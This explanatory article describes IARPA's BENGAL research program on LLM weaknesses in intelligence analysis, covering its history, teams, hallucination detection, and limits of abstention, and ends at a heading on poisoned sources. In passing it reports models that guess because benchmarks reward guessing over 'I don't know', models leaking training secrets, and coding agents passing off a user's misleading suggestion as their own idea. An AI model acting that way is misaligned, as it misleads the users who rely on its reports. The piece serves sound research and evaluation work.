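# IARPA's BENGAL program on the weaknesses of large language models in intelligence analysis

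## The program, its sponsor and the analysts it serves

BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is a United States government research program on how large language models fail when intelligence analysts use them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) runs the program and pays university and company teams to measure these failures and to write software that detects or reduces them. A model may make up a fact, reveal a secret, or repeat false material that somebody planted among its sources.

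A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers train one by feeding a very large body of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradually altering those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. Most developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, selected body of text so that it follows instructions or handles a specialist subject. What the model learns is spread across billions of parameters, with no label to show which document it came from, so nobody can look up the source of a statement or delete a single fact as one deletes a file. Training also rewards likely wording, which is sometimes false. Users can get round part of the difficulty by supplying documents with the prompt and asking for an answer based on them, which they can then check against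 the documents.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the work of the US intelligence community (IC), a group of government agencies that includes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). IARPA is part of ODNI and funds what it calls high-risk, high-payoff research, meaning projects that may well fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. It does not decide how the results are used. In *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023), an article for a general audience, IARPA left that choice to the IC and other agencies for any technology from the program.

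### A small format for a fast-moving technology

IARPA's earlier program on AI security, TrojAI, is an example of a full-sized effort. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), IARPA announced the program in February 2019, issued the solicitation that May and started work in 2020. The teams looked for "trojans", hidden alterations that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI system and methods for removing trojans once found.

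BENGAL is smaller than a full IARPA program, and IARPA calls it a super seedling. Timothy McKinnon, the program's first manager, explained the format to prospective bidders in *BENGAL Program Overview* (McKinnon, 2023). These were his slides for the proposers' day, the public event at which IARPA presents a planned program. A super seedling runs for two 12-month phases, and no team can receive more than $4 million. It covers several topics within an area of interest, whereas a full program takes on a single critical challenge. The teams have no common task, so each proposes its own project, along with the measures and target values by which IARPA should judge it.

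In phase A, a team builds a prototype to prove its concept. Phase B is optional, and IARPA uses the phase A reports and software to decide which teams go on to produce a demonstration. The software must be "turn-key", so that an agency can install and run it with little help from developers. *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), the draft technical description that bidders received, compares the tools IARPA wanted with virus scanners. McKinnon described the scientific aim more modestly, as taking an idea "from disbelief to doubt". An idea that gets that far may lead to a full program, or IARPA may hand the work over to the agencies.

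He chose the format because LLMs were changing quickly and a super seedling would let IARPA make progress in less time than a full program needs. ChatGPT was less than eleven months old when he spoke, and an agency that committed to one grand challenge for the next four or five years might well have chosen the wrong one. But the format makes results hard to compare, because each project measures success in its own way. The funding is also small. With the five teams that IARPA has since named, the ceiling implies at most $20 million for their research over the two years.

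### From the first notice to the first contracts

The public record begins on 31 July 2023, when IARPA issued a request for information, a non-binding notice that gathers ideas. Bennet (2023) reported in *IARPA Seeks Industry Information to Develop Categorization for Large Language Model Threats* that IARPA wanted help classifying the risks of LLMs. It asked about "white box" models, where the investigator has some privileged access to code or parameters, and "black box" models, where the investigator has none. In the request, which HSToday reprinted, IARPA named intelligence analysts as the intended users.

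Replies were due on 21 August. Four days later IARPA announced a coming solicitation and a proposers' day in Washington on 24 October, according to Nextgov's *IARPA teases event for large language model vulnerability mitigation tools* (2023). McKinnon's slides for that day listed summer 2024 as the tentative start. IARPA published the solicitation on 17 November. Its *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) Targeted Super Seedling* (2023), the official contracting notice, shows that the agency first set the deadline for full proposals as 19 January 2024 and then moved it to 29 January. The final deadline was 9 February.

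IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), a one-page fact sheet dated 19 December, described the program as "a two-year effort beginning in 2024" but did not yet name the teams or testers. In 2024 IARPA's director, Rick Muller, told a conference that the agency had chosen the performers, its word for the funded teams. Weslan Hansen, who reported the speech for the trade outlet MeriTalk, wrote that the program "began this year".

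More recent documents put the start two years later. IARPA's current program page, *BENGAL*, has almost the same sentence as the fact sheet, except that the two-year effort begins in 2026. *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026), a University of Illinois news story about one of the funded projects, gives the same year. A contract number also supports the later date. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges BENGAL funding under contract 56000026C0019. The seventh and eighth characters of a federal contract number show the fiscal year of the award, in this case 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

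IARPA's published documents do not resolve the conflict between the two dates. The evidence for 2026 is stronger, at least as the date when funded research began. The 2023 fact sheet was a forecast, and Hansen's sentence about the start may be based on it. Muller's remark was about the selection of teams, which could have happened in 2024 even if the contracts came much later. Edwards (2025), in *Rick Muller*, reported another speech, from May 2025, in which Muller described what IARPA wanted to understand "in the next round" of its AI security research, with TrojAI due to end that year. He listed skews introduced by training, hallucinations, and models that give up classified training data "if you ask them nicely". These are close to BENGAL's subjects, and he described them as future work. But Edwards did not connect the remarks with BENGAL, so they do not establish when the program began.

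None of these documents gives a reason for the delay. The extensions of the proposal deadline account for three weeks of it.

If BENGAL started in 2026, at least 25 months passed between its solicitation and its start, compared with at most 19 for TrojAI, the full-sized program. IARPA chose BENGAL's format for its speed, but it was slower to start than the ordinary format. The teams that wrote proposals in the winter of 2023–24 therefore began work on a different generation of models from the one available when they wrote. IARPA had some protection against this because it had excluded from the start any method that works only for particular models or versions.

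### The teams and their topics

IARPA lists five prime performers, the organizations that lead the funded teams: Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the test and evaluation partner, independently checks the teams' results and software. Steven Rieber is now the program manager; McKinnon still held the post in December 2023. On its current page, IARPA marks the solicitation as closed and mentions no other change in the program's status.

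The teams work on one or more of three topics:

- Under "AI hallucinations and inferences", they look for ways to catch ungrounded, incorrect or misleading output without also suppressing sound conclusions that go beyond the sources.
- Under "safe information flow in sensitive environments", they try to stop users and models from piecing together secrets out of harmless facts, to strip sensitive details from documents, and to make a trained model "unlearn" what it should not hold.
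- Under "working resiliently to improve poisoned sources", they develop methods for judging how good a source is and what it intends, and for extracting reliable information from a biased or incomplete one.

In 2023 the program had a fourth topic, on bias and generating contrasting viewpoints. IARPA no longer lists it, though "bias" remains in the program's name.

IARPA's page names the teams but doesn't describe their projects. Columbia's project is CEDAR, a study of hallucination that includes the University of Illinois. The paper by Dugan and colleagues, written with Google DeepMind, describes Pennsylvania's work on detecting machine-written text. The most accurate detectors are neural networks that don't give reasons for their results. Dugan and colleagues wanted a detector whose reasons a person could read.

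The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A second language model wrote a short description of each feature. The researchers then tested whether a model given only the description could predict how strongly the feature would respond to a set of documents. They trained a simple classifier only on the features that passed this test.

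On a test set unlike the training data, the best of these readable detectors caught 89.2% of the machine-written texts, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The opaque neural detector caught 53.2%, and a classifier based on grammar and punctuation caught 33.6%. On texts similar to the training data, the opaque detector did better, catching 98.9% against 81.4% for the readable one. Unfamiliar text probably matters more to an analyst, since a foreign propaganda outlet is unlikely to write like the training data. This application to intelligence work is an inference, because Dugan and colleagues write about peer review, education, admissions, journalism and content moderation. The funding acknowledgement also does not establish that detection is all that Pennsylvania's project covers.

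### What analysts do with language models

An intelligence analyst reads reports of very uneven quality and writes assessments for officials who make decisions. According to IARPA, the IC wants LLMs to quickly summarize information in many languages, with the context needed to understand it, which is close to the reading half of the analyst's job. For example, an analyst who follows a region's politics might give a model a day's worth of local news in four languages and ask what has changed since last week. McKinnon's slides went beyond summary and described models helping analysts make sense of complex events.

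The NSA and the Georgia Tech Research Institute have also used LLMs to forecast cyber threats, in a joint project described in The Next Wave (2025), an NSA technical journal.

By 2026 the agencies were reorganizing around AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the IC to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers. The NSA planned an AI mission center as part of a restructuring due to begin in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027. The CIA renamed its digital directorate, moved offensive cyber and open-source work out of it, and opened a single office for dealing with companies. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency would "take smart risks", experiment, and correct its course along the way. Another trade article, *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026), promoted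 AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, as the community's most critical new capability.

This is trade journalism, part of it written to advertise a conference, and it covers offices and purchasing more than analysts' daily work. It does establish that the agencies are adopting LLMs during BENGAL's first year, well before the program can deliver a finished tool.

IARPA has opened a second route through which such tools could reach agencies. Host (2026), in *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*, described a standing marketplace, open until July 2027 with a special focus on cyber and AI security, where companies submit products and government customers choose among offers that have already passed a review. A commercial product could reach an agency this way before any BENGAL prototype does.

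Research on these uses concentrates on collection and analysis. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of work on open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material), counted fourteen primary papers on collection and twelve on analysis, but four on human review, four on decision support and two on dissemination. Verification was also neglected. The review attributes the imbalance to collection and analysis being easier to automate and to score by computer. Checking, which the IC's own rules require, is harder to study that way.

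### The written standards

Those rules are older than LLMs. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, Congress made ODNI responsible for the quality of analysis across the agencies. In 2007, ODNI set out its requirements in two directives that every analytic office has to follow: Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, and Directive 206, on sourcing. It revised both in 2015.

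Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, including a source's access to the facts, its motives and the possibility of deception. They must state how uncertain their main judgments are, using terms the directive defines, such as "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" for 80 to 95%. They must clearly separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgments. They must also include an analysis of alternatives, setting out other explanations or outcomes that the evidence allows, especially where the uncertainty is large or a mistake would have serious consequences.

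Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in endnotes, so that a reader with the right clearance can go back to the original report. Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's reliability.

IARPA's draft technical description cites neither directive, but it calls for applications that "preserve attribution to original sources" and produce no errors, which is much of what the directives require of human authors.

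An invented case shows how easily a fluent answer falls short. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a foreign navy is about to test a new submarine, and gives a model three items. One is a local newspaper story about the shipyard hiring welders. Another is a commercial satellite image of an empty dry dock, and the last is an interview on state television in which an admiral promises sea trials "soon". The model replies:

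> The navy has completed the hull and will begin sea trials this spring, following a major expansion of the shipyard's workforce.

The sentence is clear and confident enough to go straight into a briefing, but it fails Directive 206 because it has no citations. It also fails Directive 203 in four ways. It uses "will" where the evidence supports a probability at most. It omits the admiral's interest in making the project look punctual. It presents the completed hull as a reported fact, when it is a conclusion drawn from the empty dock. It also leaves out the possibility that the yard might have moved an unfinished hull elsewhere for repairs.

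An analyst who followed the directives might write this:

> Sea trials are likely within the year. A commercial satellite image shows that the dry dock that held the hull is now empty, although it would also be empty if the yard had moved the hull for repairs. State television, which has an interest in showing the project on schedule, reports that an admiral has said trials will begin soon.

The second version is longer, and it is useful because a reader can argue with it. To turn the first version into the second, the analyst has to reread all three items and trace each phrase to its source, which uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

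The check also finds two additions. "Completed the hull" goes beyond the sources, but an expert might reasonably infer it from an empty dock, provided the text presents it as an inference. "This spring" has no support in any of the three items. A filter that deleted everything not in the sources would remove both.

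## Hallucination and legitimate inference

The simplest way to stop a model from inventing facts is to let it state only what a trusted document already contains. In its draft technical description, IARPA agreed that such methods reduce hallucinations but called them "over-restrictive". Good inferences often go beyond what a document states, and if a filter removed them, an analyst would get accurate quotations but still have to do all the reasoning. One subtopic IARPA suggested was how to get more valuable inferences from a model when no ground-truth evidence exists.

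IARPA counts any "ungrounded" output as a hallucination, which leaves the boundary between hallucination and legitimate inference unclear. If a statement counts as grounded only when a document contains it, every inference is a hallucination. A looser definition, under which the documents need only support the statement, requires someone to decide how much support is enough.

### A hard case

Suppose an analyst has two reports about a foreign army unit. According to one, the unit has cancelled all leave. According to the other, it has moved fuel to its vehicle park. The analyst asks a model for a summary, and the model writes:

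> The unit is preparing to deploy.

Neither report mentions a deployment, so a strict filter would delete the sentence. But many experienced analysts would draw the same conclusion, and a briefing without it might leave out the one thing a commander needs to learn from the two reports.

The two reports support the sentence only if combined with facts that neither contains. Onderková (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that an inference is invalid without a complete set of premises, and that people and models both fill in missing premises without saying so. Here the missing premises are that this army usually cancels leave and moves fuel before a deployment, that it seldom does so for other reasons, and that the two events are connected. An exercise or an inspection would produce the same two reports.

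An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing premises matter. Suppose the unit starts a deployment in 50 of every 1,000 months, and both signs appear in 40 of those 50. If the army holds frequent exercises, the signs might also appear in 95 of the other 950 months, so a month with both signs has a 40 in 135 chance of being a deployment month, or about 30%. If exercises are rare and the signs appear in only 19 of the other months, the chance is 40 in 59, or about 68%. In Directive 203's terms, a deployment is "unlikely" in the first army and "likely" in the second, even though the reports are identical.

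The model's unqualified sentence is wrong for both armies because it presents a probability as a fact. A useful tool would keep the conclusion, since deleting it would lose a warning, but reword it so that the analyst doesn't mistake a guess for reporting. It could write, for example, "The unit may be preparing to deploy, although an exercise would look the same."

### Four kinds of statement

The standard research vocabulary has no separate category for sound inferences. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe two common ways of classifying errors. The first separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add something the source does not contain, even if it is true. The inference "The unit is preparing to deploy" is extrinsic, and so is an invented date for the deployment, although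 the two pose very different problems for an analyst. The second separates failures of factuality, where the output conflicts with the real world or can't be verified, from failures of faithfulness, where the output departs from the document, the user's instructions or its own logic.

It is more useful here to separate four kinds of statement:

| Kind of statement | Definition | Example from the hard case |
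|---|---|---|
| Factual error | It is false, whatever the documents state | "The unit has never deployed abroad", when it has |
| Unfaithfulness to a source | It misreports a document | "The unit has shortened leave", when the report has it cancelling leave |
| Unsupported claim | Neither the documents nor reasonable background knowledge gives grounds for it | "The unit will deploy on Friday" |
| Supported inference | No document states it, but the documents and some defensible assumptions make it plausible | "The unit may be preparing to deploy" |

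A statement can be faithful to a report and still be false, because the report may be wrong, and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true if the unit happens to leave on Friday. The rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as separate from truth. Annotators read summaries of documents to which the researchers had added false or controversial claims. They marked a summary as faithful only if it repeated the claim at full strength, so a summary that corrected the claim or toned it down failed. That standard is right for an analyst who needs to know what a source asserted, since a silent correction would hide the evidence that the source is unreliable.

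Automatic graders tend to class supported inferences with unsupported claims. Under one set of instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), the grading model must accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every claim in it, and must reject it when in doubt. One type of hallucination in *BenHalluEval* (2026), a test of models in Bengali that is unrelated to IARPA's program, is a conclusion that "cannot be logically inferred" from the text. The deployment does not strictly follow from the leave and the fuel, so that inference could fail both standards.

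Onderková and her colleagues found some evidence that strict graders are also poor judges of insight. They had models write observations about Wikipedia tables, then compared automatic scores with human ones. The scores from two graders trained to test whether a table entails a sentence correlated with the human scores at only 0.11 and 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. General-purpose LLMs used as graders reached 0.53, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

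### Readers disagree about support

People also disagree with one another about which inferences are legitimate. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, studied this with amateur short stories. In one example, a story describes "strange figures" taking somebody away, and the summary calls it an alien abduction. Many readers accept that, but others correctly object that the story never mentions aliens.

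The researchers paid three annotators to judge whether claims in summaries were faithful to the stories. All three agreed on 76% of the claims in summaries written by people and 73% of those in summaries written by LLMs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ambiguity therefore comes with summarizing, whether people or LLMs do it. The researchers also had a model write some claims meant to be ambiguous and others meant to be clear. The annotators all agreed on 27% of the ambiguous claims and 56% of the clear ones.

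Subbiah and colleagues proposed replacing yes-or-no judgments of faithfulness with a score based on the amount of rewriting a claim needs. A second model rewrites any claim that is ambiguous or unfaithful. The rewriting raised agreement among the annotators by 21 percentage points. For the army unit, this approach would give the analyst an edited sentence, whereas a filter would remove the sentence.

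But the rewrites are easier to agree on partly because they return to the story's own words, changing "aliens" back to "strange figures". The same method could reduce the model's summary to "The unit has cancelled leave and moved fuel", which nobody would dispute but which omits the warning. An analyst needs a summary that keeps the interpretation and labels it as one, and a system that does this is harder to build and to score.

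### Detecting errors by asking again

A tool can check a statement against documents only if it has the right documents. Many detectors instead look for signs of uncertainty in the randomness of how a model generates text.

At each step, a model gives every candidate for the next word a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one candidate at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, because the software divides each score by the temperature before converting it. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has an 88% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2. At temperatures close to zero, the software almost always draws the candidate with the highest score.

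Farquhar and colleagues used this randomness in a method called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. "1998" and "It moved there in 1998" go together. A second model usually does the grouping, by testing whether each answer implies the other.
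3. Work out each group's share of the answers, p.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over the groups.
5. Flag the answer if H is above a threshold, which the developer sets using questions with known answers.

Suppose an analyst asks when a unit moved to its present base. Out of ten answers, seven are 1998, two are 1996 and one is 2001. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so H = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80. For ten samples, H ranges from zero, when all the answers are identical (the only share is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero), to 2.30, when they are all different.

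The last case is the method's main weakness. Semantic entropy measures only how consistent a model's answers are, so if the model learned a wrong date in training and repeats it ten times, H is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers.

Entropy can also give a false alarm. Suppose the analyst asks what the army unit is doing, and the model answers seven times that it is preparing to deploy, twice that it is on exercise and once that it is moving to another base. The entropy is again 0.80, yet each answer is reasonable, and together they come close to the analysis of alternatives that Directive 203 requires. A tool that suppressed every high-entropy answer would therefore suppress inferences most often when the evidence is inconclusive, which is when analysts most need them.

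Other detectors have the same limitation. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested several that use the model's own probabilities. Their scores separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones better than they separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Without evidence from outside the model, such detectors can measure only the model's confidence.

### How well detectors work

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

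By this measure, detectors are useful but far from dependable. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) more recently measured it at about 0.82 with a small Llama model answering trivia questions, and the score hardly changed when the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1.0. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also found that higher temperatures made the answers more varied without consistently improving detection.

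To find out what such scores mean for a user, Yona and colleagues simulated a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and withholds the answers that a detector with an AUROC of 0.71 rates most likely to be wrong. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or 390 of the 750 it would otherwise give per 1,000 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%. It falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more, well above what any method they reviewed achieves on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

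The simulated model was well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched, on average, how often it was right. But a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers. AUROC measures discrimination, the separate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Comparing detectors has been difficult because each research group used its own models, prompts and data. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets, including question answering, summaries, computer code and dialogue. A detector that did well on one kind of task or one model often did less well on another. Access to a model's internal activity raised the best scores but did not reliably improve results. Gathering the evidence, such as repeated samples,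 often took more computation than any other step. Some methods avoid this extra computation, such as the detector in *HALT* (2026), which uses only the probabilities that the model produces while writing its answer.

In OpenHalDet, another LLM compares each response with reference answers and labels it "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". No label marks a plausible inference, so the benchmark can't show whether a detector wrongly flags such inferences as hallucinations, which limits its use for IARPA's purposes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *PRISM*, that existing benchmarks score how badly a model hallucinates but give little insight into where the hallucination arose.

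#### Errors that repeat

Average scores also hide how much harder it is to detect errors that repeat than errors that vary. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four models each question three times and picked out the questions that a model never got right. When they asked one model what sport Masahito Noto plays, it answered baseball all three times, though he plays football. When all three wrong answers differed, disagreement among them was a good sign of error, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96. When at least two matched, the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.55, about as good as guessing or worse.

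Darshan and colleagues stress that some of that difference is circular, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures agreement. They therefore kept the sorting but changed the detector, measuring how much the full responses differed in wording and in meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Repeated errors were also common, making up 59 to 77% of the wrong answers from the two models that write from left to right, as most LLMs do.

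Raising the temperature does not correct such errors. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), models that had given a confident wrong answer repeated it in at least 82% of new samples at temperatures up to 0.5. At 0.7, a Mistral model repeated it in 68% of samples and a Qwen model in 72%, and the correct answer appeared in fewer than 7.1%. At 1.0, the wrong answer became less common, but only because the text was becoming incoherent.

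#### Other languages and outside evidence

Detectors that use a model's internal activity could in principle notice an error that the model repeats. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained such detectors on six models in English and Arabic. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average AUROC ranged from 0.57 for one model on an Arabic dataset to 0.83 for another on an English one. For every model, the detectors did worse when trained in one language and tested in the other. This matters for an intelligence service, which wants summaries of sources in many languages but will have labeled training data for only some of them.

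Checking answers against a reference work should help most with errors the model repeats, since the reference doesn't share the model's mistakes. In *Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs*, Hasan and Chowdhury (2026) built a system that searches collections of questions and passages and can write and run small programs to check calculations. It scored 0.956 in a public contest, on a measure that combines how many hallucinations a system catches with how many of its alarms are right. That score is not comparable with an AUROC, and the contest questions had answers that somebody could look up. Alansari and Luqman warn that detectors of this type depend heavily on the quality of the reference material, and many intelligence questions have no reliable reference.

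Most of these experiments used open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, much weaker than the commercial models agencies could buy in late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to find. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

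### The CEDAR project

CEDAR (Characterizing, Explaining, and Defending Against Risks for LLMs) is the BENGAL project that most directly addresses the distinction between hallucination and inference. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia, who worked on the study of short stories, leads the project, and Dilek Hakkani-Tur and Heng Ji run the work at the University of Illinois. According to Adams, the team wants to measure and reduce hallucination while "preserving implicit inferences", which are conclusions that a text supports without stating them. It plans to cover summaries, dialogue and questions that require a lot of knowledge, in English and other languages.

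The Illinois group's detector uses what Hakkani-Tur calls consistency trajectories. Semantic entropy samples answers at a single temperature, whereas the trajectory method tracks how the answers change as the temperature changes. For example, a model might answer each of two questions the same way ten times out of ten at a temperature of 0.3. At 1.0, it might repeat its first answer nine times out of ten but its second only four times. Both answers have an entropy of zero at 0.3, so only the change between temperatures shows that the second was less secure.

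Hakkani-Tur told Adams that the shape of the trajectory separates six conditions: stable knowledge, lucky guesses, stable misinformation, fragile misinformation, uncertain but correct answers, and cases where the model does not know. She also said the method outperforms standard entropy-based approaches. Adams's article gives no figures or test conditions for this, and the team does not appear to have published a paper on the method under the project's name, so nobody outside the team can yet check the claim.

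A separate study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), had a model forecast events at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of matching answers fell steadily from 66% to 30%, but accuracy stayed at about 37% until the temperature passed 1.6. On average, then, the loss of consistency at higher temperatures has little to do with whether the answers are right. CEDAR's method could still work, because it depends on differences between individual questions, which an average doesn't show, but it would have to separate those differences from the overall decline in consistency.

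Two of the six conditions, "stable knowledge" and "stable misinformation", may look the same to an analyst, who has only the model's responses. A researcher who has the right answers can easily tell them apart. *FAITH* (2026) also relies on known answers for its similar scheme of four states, one of which is a model that settles on a single answer and is never correct.

Hakkani-Tur acknowledged that no current method can detect when a model is confidently wrong at every temperature. Ji similarly said that overconfident hallucinations look identical to confident correct answers. Adams's article calls this undetectable condition "fragile misinformation", a puzzling term because the error persists at every temperature.

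The admission may be slightly too strong. Darshan and colleagues also tested two diffusion models, a less common type of LLM that starts with blanked-out text and fills in the words over many steps. A detector that tracked how a single answer formed, without comparing it with other samples, separated repeated errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.79. However, those errors had repeated at a single setting, not at every temperature. The two models also often failed in different ways. Among the questions both got wrong, the first model had repeated its error on 248, and the second model's answers varied on 181 of those. This suggests that a second model could serve as a check, although the second model tended to vary its answers anyway.

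Rewording the question is another way to test an answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) put each question to models in up to 30 equivalent wordings. For some questions that a model usually got wrong, at least one wording produced the right answer. On those questions, a Gemma model typically answered correctly in 17% of the wordings and a Llama model in 13%. On other questions, the models were confidently wrong in every wording, so this method also misses some errors.

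*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that some answers scored above 0.8 on an ordinary consistency test but did badly on a test of the model's consistency across neighboring questions. These fragile answers tended to concern obscure facts, which analysts ask about more than most users do.

#### Dialogue

CEDAR also found that models invent speakers' names and details when they write or summarize dialogue, Hakkani-Tur said, and fill gaps with assumptions that nobody stated. Longer conversations make this worse. The group found that a model is more likely to agree with an earlier statement if the text attributes it to a human.

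The researchers are trying two remedies. One flattens the conversation into a list of extracted statements, which the model then treats as facts to work from. The other attributes the earlier turns to software agents instead of people. Without a remedy, an analyst who suggests an explanation early in a long session might get it back later as the model's own conclusion. *XYEval* (2026) has evidence of a similar problem in programming. Coding agents presented a misleading suggestion as their own idea ("I think") more than twice as often when users had given them that suggestion as when they had not.

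Flattening could work against the project's main aim, though. The sentence "The unit may be going on exercise, but I doubt it" contains both a claim and the speaker's judgment of it, and a list of facts could easily leave out the doubt. Adams does not report whether the group has tested for this.

The Illinois team is also working on better control over how models acquire new knowledge and what they keep in memory. It is using simulations of possible outcomes to support slower, more deliberate reasoning. Another aim, according to Ji, is to train models to recognize when they lack the knowledge to answer and to reply "I don't know".

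### Whether hallucination is inevitable

IARPA's draft invited bidders to investigate whether hallucinations are inevitable. Several mathematical results seem to show that they are, but each depends on assumptions about what the model has to do and what counts as a hallucination.

The broadest arguments come from the theory of computation. Xu and colleagues (2024) and Banerjee and colleagues (2025), whose work Yona and colleagues summarize, proved that no computable model can learn every true function or verify every truth. One of the techniques, diagonalization, starts with a numbered list of all possible models. It then defines a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer on question one, from the second model's answer on question two, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. The proof holds for any computer program, but it doesn't show how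 often a model will be wrong about questions an analyst would ask.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) tied the problem more closely to how developers train models. They showed that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes invent facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as a private person's birthday. Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) proved that there is a trade-off between avoiding false statements and producing a wide range of output. Below a certain rate of hallucination, the model can only repeat a narrow set of safe statements.

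Kalai returned to the question with other colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first half of their argument concerns the initial training on a large body of text. They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a judge if it accepts every statement whose probability is above a threshold. If it rarely generated errors, it would be a good judge. When facts follow no pattern and the training text barely covers them, no judge could do well, so the model must generate errors too. They estimate that it does so at roughly twice the judge's error rate or more. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only this initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

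The second half explains why later training doesn't fix the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who want high scores end up with models that guess, as students do in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

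Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, it loses three points for an error. The 30% guess now earns an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, so the model does better to abstain. An answer with exactly a 75% chance of being right earns zero on average, so the threshold is the break-even point.

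Kalai and colleagues themselves state an objection to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Any model that is free to abstain can avoid false statements in the same way. The proofs by diagonalization avoid this objection only because they require the correct answer to every question, so they count "I don't know" as a failure. It is reasonable to call such a failure imperfect knowledge, but an analyst wouldn't call it a hallucination.

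Abstaining has a downside, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues shows, and models differ in how well they do it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests whether a model abstains when it should and whether its confidence in its answers is accurate. Claude-4.5-Haiku abstained most reliably, but the accuracy of its confidence was only average. Claude-5-Sonnet abstained less often, had the most accurate confidence of the models tested, and ranked first overall. Some questions come with a document from which the researchers have removed the requested value. This resembles an analyst's situation, because the model has to detect that the source doesn't contain the answer.

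But a model that abstains whenever a source doesn't state the answer would never infer that the army unit might deploy. Yona and colleagues suggest a third option, in which the model answers and expresses its uncertainty. They would call only confident errors hallucinations, and treat a suitably hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis for the user to consider. The hedge must reflect the model's uncertainty about that answer, since adding "possibly" to every answer would not help the user judge any of them. They accept that the model would still make errors with full confidence, and that only better knowledge can remove those.

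Of the approaches in this debate, this one fits intelligence work best because it keeps inferences and labels them, but it still falls short of what Directive 203 requires. In Yona and colleagues' scheme, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, whereas an analyst's "likely" refers to the chance that the event will happen. A model could forecast nine times out of ten that the unit will deploy even if the chance of deployment isn't 90%. In the forecasting experiments in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the model put its confidence at about 50% on average but was right 37% of the time.

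## Unreliable, deceptive and poisoned sources

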